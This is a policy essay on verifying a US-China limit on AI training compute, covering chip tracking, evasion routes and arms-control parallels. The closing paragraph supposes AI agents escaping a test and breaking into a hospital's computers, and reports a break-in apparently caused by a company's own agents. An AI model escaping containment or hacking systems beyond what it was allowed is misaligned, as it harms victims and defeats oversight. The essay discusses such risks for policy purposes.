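Suppose the two governments banned any training run of more than 10²⁶ calculations, one of the thresholds in China's draft export rule. A chip like Nvidia's H100 performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations per second during training, or about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ in a day. A run at the limit would take 30,000 chips about 96 days, or 100,000 chips about 29 days. The 30,000 chips would draw around 40 megawatts, about as much as 30,000 American homes.

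Inspectors would need to check three things:

1. **Chips.** A handful of factories make the most advanced ones, so inspectors could record each chip as it left the factory and later check that it was where its owner said it was.
2. **Data centers.** Satellites can spot large buildings with heavy cooling equipment and power lines, and utilities know who uses the electricity.
3. **Training runs.** Inspectors would have to find out what the chips were doing, because a data center that is training a new model looks much the same from outside as one answering customers' questions.

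Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to do the last of these in his 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* Each chip would occasionally save a record of the model it was working on. The developer would keep a log of the whole training run, and inspectors could repeat small parts of it to see whether the log matched the chips' records. A developer could still cheat with chips that nobody knew about, so the scheme also depends on tracking chips from the factory.

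Inspectors who came every three months could miss a 29-day training run unless the chips kept records that their owner couldn't alter.

### Where checking would fail

A secret project would need only a small share of a country's chips. Thirty thousand would be about 3 percent of the number China is thought to have added in 2024. Smugglers have brought chips into China that appear on no official list, and Huawei makes others that American officials can't count at the factory. A developer could also divide a training run among several ordinary-looking data centers, though moving data between them would slow the work.

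China has reason to distrust American verification equipment. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain suspected backdoors in its H20 chip, and it would presumably be more suspicious of a chip that openly kept records for foreign inspectors. American companies would also worry that Chinese inspectors who can verify a training run may learn how to copy or sabotage it.

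Better methods would gradually weaken any fixed limit. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. If that continued, the 10²⁶ limit would age like this:

| Years after the agreement | What a run at the limit could match, by today's methods | Limit that would hold capability steady | Chips needed to reach that lower limit in 96 days |
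|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ calculations | 10²⁶ | 30,000 |
| 2 | 8 × 10²⁶ | 1.25 × 10²⁵ | 3,750 |
| 4 | 6.4 × 10²⁷ | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | About 470 |

After four years, inspectors would be looking for a project that could fit in part of one building, and newer chips would make it even smaller. The eight-month figure is uncertain. A slowdown might lengthen it, because researchers would have fewer large experiments to learn from, but AI systems that do research could shorten it. A limit on computing power could therefore give the two governments a few more years, but probably not decades.

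The limit would also not prevent some kinds of progress. A company that obeyed it could still run thousands of copies of a finished model to search for better methods, and improve the model through many smaller rounds of training. To stop this, the governments would have to restrict how companies use their models internally, and that use is much harder to see than a new data center.

Staff might reveal a project that satellites miss, because a large one needs hundreds of skilled people and some of them would probably talk. Beijing would benefit more from this, since American employees can go to Congress or the newspapers at less risk than their Chinese counterparts. An agreement that protected and rewarded informants in both countries would help, but Washington would be right to expect fewer informants in China.

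A slowdown may still be possible, because checking doesn't have to be perfect. The more a country fears losing control of AI, the less sure it needs to be that its rival will hold back, as the payoff table in the case against racing showed. It can therefore accept weaker inspections, so better evidence about the danger might help an agreement as much as better inspections would.

### Who would have to stop

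Even with perfect inspections, the two governments would have to agree on where to set the limit. Several American models have probably exceeded 10²⁶ calculations, while the largest Chinese runs were thought to have used about 2 × 10²⁵ as of October. A shared limit of 10²⁶ would therefore stop the Americans but let Chinese runs grow fivefold. Washington could instead propose that each country stay at its current level, but that would make the American lead permanent, and Beijing has no obvious reason to accept it.

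Naval powers had a similar argument a century ago. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed the United States, Britain and Japan battleships in a ratio of 5 to 5 to 3. All three saved a great deal of money, but many Japanese officers resented the smaller share, and Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave.

A trade might narrow the disagreement. China wants chips and the United States wants assurance about what China does with them, so Washington could sell a limited number on condition that inspectors could check their use. People who want to keep the American lead would object that the sale gives away the country's main advantage. That objection would be valid if the checks failed, because China would still have the chips.

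The two governments also disagree about who should do the checking. Beijing wants a central role for the United Nations, whereas Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan. That needn't rule out inspections. American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile sites under a treaty between just their two governments, and a similar treaty would address Kratsios's objection better than a new world body would.

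### Are the talks a cover for racing?

Tech Times quotes Chris McGuire, who led AI policy toward China at Biden's National Security Council, as saying that China "will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety". He says that in the earlier dialogue, American experts came to discuss safety but their Chinese counterparts kept raising export controls, and he concluded that China's priority was catching up.

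McGuire worked on the policy, so his account deserves weight. But a government short of chips would complain about export controls whether or not it feared losing control of AI. American officials have been just as open about wanting to win. Bessent said in May that Washington could hold the talks "because we are in the lead", and after the Shenzhen summit he said "We must stay ahead" (quoted by Frudd). Three days before the summit, the Commerce Department had tightened its chip rules again. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade professor, thinks the Americans want to manage risks jointly while keeping their advantage (quoted in Global Times, *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*, 2026).

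Both governments are talking while they race, and neither hides it very well, so the talks provide little cover. The greater danger is that a dialogue with an impressive name will satisfy people who would otherwise demand a limit. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, similarly asks whether the leaders' talk of "strategic stability" will restrain the countries' wider rivalry or conceal it.

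### How arms control began

The best argument for the incident channel is that nuclear arms control also started with a way to talk. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests that August. In 1971 they agreed to notify each other at once of any accident that might lead to a nuclear explosion. In 1972 they signed their first limits on missile forces, which they checked mainly by satellite. They did not accept regular inspections on each other's soil until 1987.

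That history suggests that rivals can begin with modest promises and add checks as they learn to trust the process. One contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* on the May summit called the new institutions for dealing with shared vulnerabilities one of the summit's important but less noticed achievements. Unofficial meetings can help too. American and Soviet scientists discussed test bans privately before their governments signed one. *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (Ruwitch, 2026) describes an informal network of think tanks and universities where American and Chinese experts now discuss the dangers of AI.

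But the hotline didn't slow the arms race. The Soviet stockpile grew roughly tenfold between 1963 and its peak in 1986. The first missile limits came nine years after the hotline, and people who expect superintelligence soon don't think governments have that long. A channel is also useless if one side won't answer, as when China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

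Still, the AI channel could do some good right away. Suppose an American company's agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese hospital's computers. Beijing would see an attack coming from the United States, and a quick explanation might prevent retaliation. But the American government would first have to know whose agents they were. In July, Hugging Face disclosed a break-in, and OpenAI took four days to find that its own agents were probably responsible. Had the victim been Chinese, Washington could not have explained the attack to Beijing during those four days. For the channel to work, each country needs to require companies to track their agents and report escapes immediately.
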